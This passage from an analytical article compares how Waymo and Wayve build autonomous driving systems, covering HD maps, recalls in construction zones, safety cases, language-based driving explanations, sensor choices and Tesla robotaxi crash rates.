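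If a map that is right 99% of the time shows a sign that the cameras don't detect, the chance that the sign is there depends on visibility. In clear daylight, when the cameras miss one sign in a thousand, it is only 9%. In fog that hides half of all signs, it is 98%. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that better AI can't fully make up for a missing HD map. For signs in fog he is probably right, because slowing down makes a missed sign less dangerous but doesn't reveal it.

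A local driver would remember the sign. Wayve's model may also have memorised it, if the street was in its training data and the model memorises places as Poh and colleagues' models did. But engineers can't find and correct information spread over a network's weights as easily as they can an entry in a map.

### What a map costs

Neither Waymo nor Wayve appears to have published the cost of mapping a city or keeping the map current. A rough calculation suggests the survey driving would be cheap. Surveying 5,000 km of streets six times at 25 km/h takes 1,200 hours, which would cost $120,000 at an assumed $100 an hour for the car and driver. Surveying 506 such cities would cost about $61 million, which is small compared with the $1.2 billion Wayve raised in February 2026. Processing and checking the survey data would add to this, perhaps by a lot. Carmakers also need coverage of the roads between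 cities, and Great Britain alone has about 400,000 km of road.

How current a map stays depends on how often a suitable car passes. If the average junction changes once in five years and a survey car returns once a year, about 9% of junctions will be out of date at any moment. If a car that reports changes passes once a week, the share falls to about 0.2%. Waymo's taxis can easily pass that often in the districts they serve. Customers' cars can do this too, and Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, already builds maps from the data such cars send back. This weakens the claim that maps can't cover a whole country, though a weekly pass can still miss roadworks that last two days.

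Engineering may be the bigger expense. Dickmann, who took part in a Mercedes-Benz automated drive in 2013, writes that with the older modular systems, each new place or vehicle required redoing part of the engineering and the safety case. Waymo's recent launches suggest that its system needs much less rework, but the company still maps each city and validates the system there before opening.

### Roadworks

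Roadworks are the usual example of a map's weakness. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, lists 13 cases of the company's cars driving into construction zones on freeways. In April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars and said the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

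Waymo doesn't list an outdated map among the reasons. The cars failed to respond properly to signs and cones, which a car without a map would also have relied on. The new software recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks in advance, and a fleet that already uses a map can record them on it. Wayve could get some of the same warnings from ordinary navigation data.

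There is much less evidence about Wayve. In Detroit, its operator had to steer around a worker. In Leonberg, Dickmann got ready to intervene at blind corners around temporary construction, but the car slowed early and kept to its lane. Kendall described a worker unrolling something like a carpet at a pedestrian crossing, where the car had to judge whether it could pass. These are only anecdotes, whereas Waymo's mistakes are on record because its cars were driving themselves and the company had to report the defect. An operator in a Wayve car would probably have braked at the cones, and the public would not have heard about it.

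### One temporary traffic light, two systems

A water company might dig up half a street and put up a portable traffic light that isn't on the HD map. The light might be red while the one open lane looks clear.

From Waymo's descriptions, its encoder should combine the cameras' view of the light with the lidar's outline of the barriers and list both as objects. At a permanent junction, the map can help show which light controls which lane, but here the network has to infer this without the map. It then proposes a path that stops at the light, and the validation layer checks the path against traffic law. If the encoder misses the light, the map can't help, and it may even do harm if the network has learned to predict lights only where the map shows them. The validation layer could still block a path that doesn't stop, but only if it detects the light in some other way.

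Wayve's network doesn't use an HD map, so no map can conflict with what its cameras show. It handles a portable traffic light like any other, and its training data probably includes plenty of them, since they are common in Britain. But Wayve's published descriptions include nothing that guarantees the car will stop. If most drivers in the recordings were behind another vehicle at these lights, the network may have learned to follow the vehicle ahead, and could follow it through a light that has just turned red.

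The designs can also differ in how they treat weak evidence. Suppose low sun makes a traffic light hard to read, and there is a 40% chance that it is red. A modular system that passes on only detections above 50% would give its planner no sign of a red light, and the car would drive on. If running a red light is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, and a needless stop counts as 1, the expected harm is 40 for driving on and 0.6 for stopping. A single network can learn to act on such evidence. Engineers could add the 40% to the interface between modules, but they would have to anticipate every useful quantity. Waymo has largely met this objection by passing embeddings between its modules as well as lists of objects.

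If a car runs a red light, the fault is easier to trace in a modular design. Waymo's engineers can check whether the system's list of objects included the light. If it didn't, detection failed, and if it did, the fault is probably in planning. Wayve's engineers can rerun the scene in simulation with the light removed. If the planned path stays the same, the light had no effect on it. They would then train the network on more scenes like that one, but because training can also change how the car behaves in other situations, they would have to retest those too.

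Kendall said that Wayve retrains its large models "month on month". This lets the company correct them often, but it also makes it less likely that the cars used the same weights throughout the roadshow.

### When a written limit helps

Written rules let engineers set a limit before the car drives and test whether the software stays within it. Thirumalai argued to Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road has no refresh button. He said Waymo had found that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet its safety standard at its operating scale. Waymo doesn't appear to have published those results, so outsiders can't judge how far short the systems fell or whether a newer one would pass.

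Rules work less well in situations that nobody planned for. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road that April. Rules can also conflict, and the freeway recall shows how hard it is to rank hazards. Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, told Reuters that human drivers stay safe in such cases by becoming more cautious when they don't know what will happen next. A network can learn to do the same, but Wayve has not published figures on how reliably its model does so.

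A check can also block good paths. At five plans a second, it runs 18,000 times an hour. If it wrongly rejects one plan in 10,000, the car will brake or hesitate needlessly nearly twice an hour. At one in a million, this happens about once every 56 hours. Kendall's complaint that hybrid systems add cost and complexity is fair if the rules try to cover every situation. It applies less to a few simple limits, such as never planning a path through a solid object, because nobody has to predict how the object got there.

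### Making a safety case for one network

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that engineers can support with evidence. For a modular car, the claim that it stops for pedestrians at crossings might rest on three others: it detects them in time, predicts that they will cross, and brakes. If these fail with probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃*, then:

P(car fails to stop) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃

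If each of the three parts fails at one crossing in 100,000, the car fails at no more than three in 100,000. Engineers can test detection on recorded images, without driving. With a single network, they may be able to test only the final behaviour. By the rule of three, they would need 100,000 crossings without a failure, on the road or in a simulator they trust, to support the same limit with 95% confidence. They may need to repeat much of this after retraining. The modular estimate, though, holds only if engineers test each part under the conditions in which it operates in the car.

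Kendall replies to doubters such as Dickmann that it was reasonable to criticize networks as opaque five or ten years ago, but that engineers now have good tools for studying how networks reach their decisions. He thinks it "naive" to expect to trace a complex machine's action to a single line of code. The same applies to Waymo's large networks, though engineers can at least check the objects and lanes those networks output against reality.

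Wayve is also working on other kinds of evidence. Its DriveSafeAI project with Warwick covers test scenario generation, software architecture, model evaluation and simulator validation, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that Wayve's way of handling unusual situations is one of several that may succeed. He still expects it to take at least a decade to deploy driverless systems safely across the United States.

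### LINGO and explanations in words

Wayve's most distinctive answer to the charge of opacity is a pair of models that describe driving in words. It released LINGO-1 in 2023. According to the press release in Silicon Canals' *Robot car talk*, Wayve trained the model on recordings of expert drivers commenting aloud as they drove. LINGO-1 commented on driving but did not drive, as Safe Car News explains. LINGO-2 followed in 2024 and does both. Wayve tested it on public roads, according to Automotive World's *Driving with Language*. Kendall suggested that regulators might one day question such a model about its decisions. He said in 2025 that running it in the car was difficult on the hardware then on the market, though NVIDIA's Thor should be powerful enough.

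A fluent explanation can be wrong about the cause. At the zebra crossing in Leonberg, Dickmann's car slowed as a family stepped out, but a vehicle ahead was also braking. A model trained on human commentary would probably mention the family, because a human driver would, even if the network had reacted only to the vehicle. LINGO-1 is especially prone to this because it explains driving that it didn't do. LINGO-2 produces both the words and the driving, which links them more closely but doesn't ensure that they depend on the same things in the scene.

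Wayve researchers Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SimLingo* that a driving model's answers can be inconsistent with its behaviour unless training ties language to action. Their camera-only model learns to drive in simulation, to answer questions, and to match its planned path to instructions. The third task tests whether words can change what the car does, but not whether the model's later explanations are the real reasons for what it did.

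To test whether LINGO's explanations give the real reasons for the car's behavior, engineers could collect 100 cases where the model explained that it had slowed for a pedestrian, use GAIA to remove the pedestrian from each scene, and run the driving model again. If the car still slowed in 60 of them, the pedestrian wasn't necessary to make it slow in those cases, and the explanations would be a poor guide for a regulator. Wayve doesn't appear to have published such a test. Until it does, LINGO's explanations are better used to suggest problems for engineers to investigate than as evidence in a safety case.

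### Sensors are a separate choice

A company can give up HD maps and keep lidar, as Wayve has done for its robotaxi prototype.

| | HD map | Lidar | Separate check on planned paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's robotaxis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wayve's test car at Leonberg, 2025 | No | No | Unclear |
| Wayve's Nissan Leaf prototype, 2026 | No | One unit | Unclear |
| Tesla's robotaxis | No | No | Unclear |

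Wayve and Waymo largely agree about sensors for driverless cars. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo's models had far better visibility when cameras, lidar and radar worked together. Kendall thinks cameras alone are enough for driver assistance and could reach human level, but that radar and lidar would help cars go beyond that level in preventing accidents. He put the cost of all-round cameras, all-round radar and a front lidar at under $2,000. That is less than a cent a mile for a taxi that lasts 300,000 miles, but the cost matters much more to a carmaker selling an inexpensive model.

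### Tesla's driverless taxis

Tesla's robotaxis are the strongest evidence that a car can drive unsupervised without an HD map or lidar. Tesla began removing safety monitors from them on 22 January 2026. By November the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, drivers still supervise the cars.

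The record is short. Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than a million by 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. A blogger critical of the company, Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, puts the total at nearly 2 million by the end of September and counts 24 driverless crashes in federal reports. Combining the two accounts gives approximate rates:

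| Period in 2026 | Driverless miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 380,000 | 9 | 24 |
| August | 620,000 | 9 | 15 |
| September | Nearly 1 million | 6 | About 6 |

The mileage dates don't match the calendar months exactly, and some of the fall could be due to chance. Still, these figures don't support Motorhead's view that the robotaxis are getting less safe. September's rate is close to Waymo's 6.0 per million miles in California that summer, but the two counts may not include the same kinds of minor contact. Tesla's total mileage is also tiny compared with the 270 million miles in the latest safety analysis by Waymo (2026).

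Kothari notes that Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles in December without saying whether that included supervised driving. Adding 8 million driverless miles in two months would have required each of its roughly 1,300 cars to cover almost 100 miles a day. The total seems more likely to include supervised miles.

Tesla also relies on people to drive some cars remotely. Motorhead found five crashes with a remote operator at the controls, three of them since January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, describes a remote operator driving at the time.

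It is hard to tell how many of Tesla's crashes a map would have prevented. The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seater without a steering wheel, had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Four happened in driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes that caused injuries happened in tests with a driver. An HD map doesn't show parked cars or moving obstacles, so it might not have helped in the low-speed crashes.

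A map could help with school zones, because their locations are fixed. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition, supported by three videos, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in these zones. The agency is still deciding whether to investigate. A map would probably help less with stopped school buses, which Waymo has had trouble with, because it can't show where a bus will stop.

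Tesla's experience supports Wayve's belief that driverless cars can do without HD maps, but not the idea that dropping the map makes expansion easy. Tesla's supervised software already works across North America, yet its driverless service covers only parts of a few cities. Some of the delay comes from regulation, which is why the company has concentrated on Texas and Florida. Even there, it limits the cars to geofenced areas, which it adds one by one.

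### Wayve and Waymo compared

| | Wayve | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Cameras, radar and a navigation route in the 2025 test cars; the robotaxi prototype adds lidar; no HD map | Cameras, lidar, radar and an HD map |
| Preparation per city | No mapping or local tuning before supervised drives; a driverless service would need local approval and testing | Mapping, supervised testing, a readiness review and employee-only rides |
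| Places driven under supervision | More than 500 cities in 2025, by Wayve's count; Uber rides in London since September 2026 | Cities before launch, and test cities such as London and Tokyo; no comparable total |
| Places served without a driver | None | 15 American cities in October 2026 |
| Published safety data | No crash or intervention rate for the roadshow | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 220 million driverless miles to March 2026, according to Waymo |
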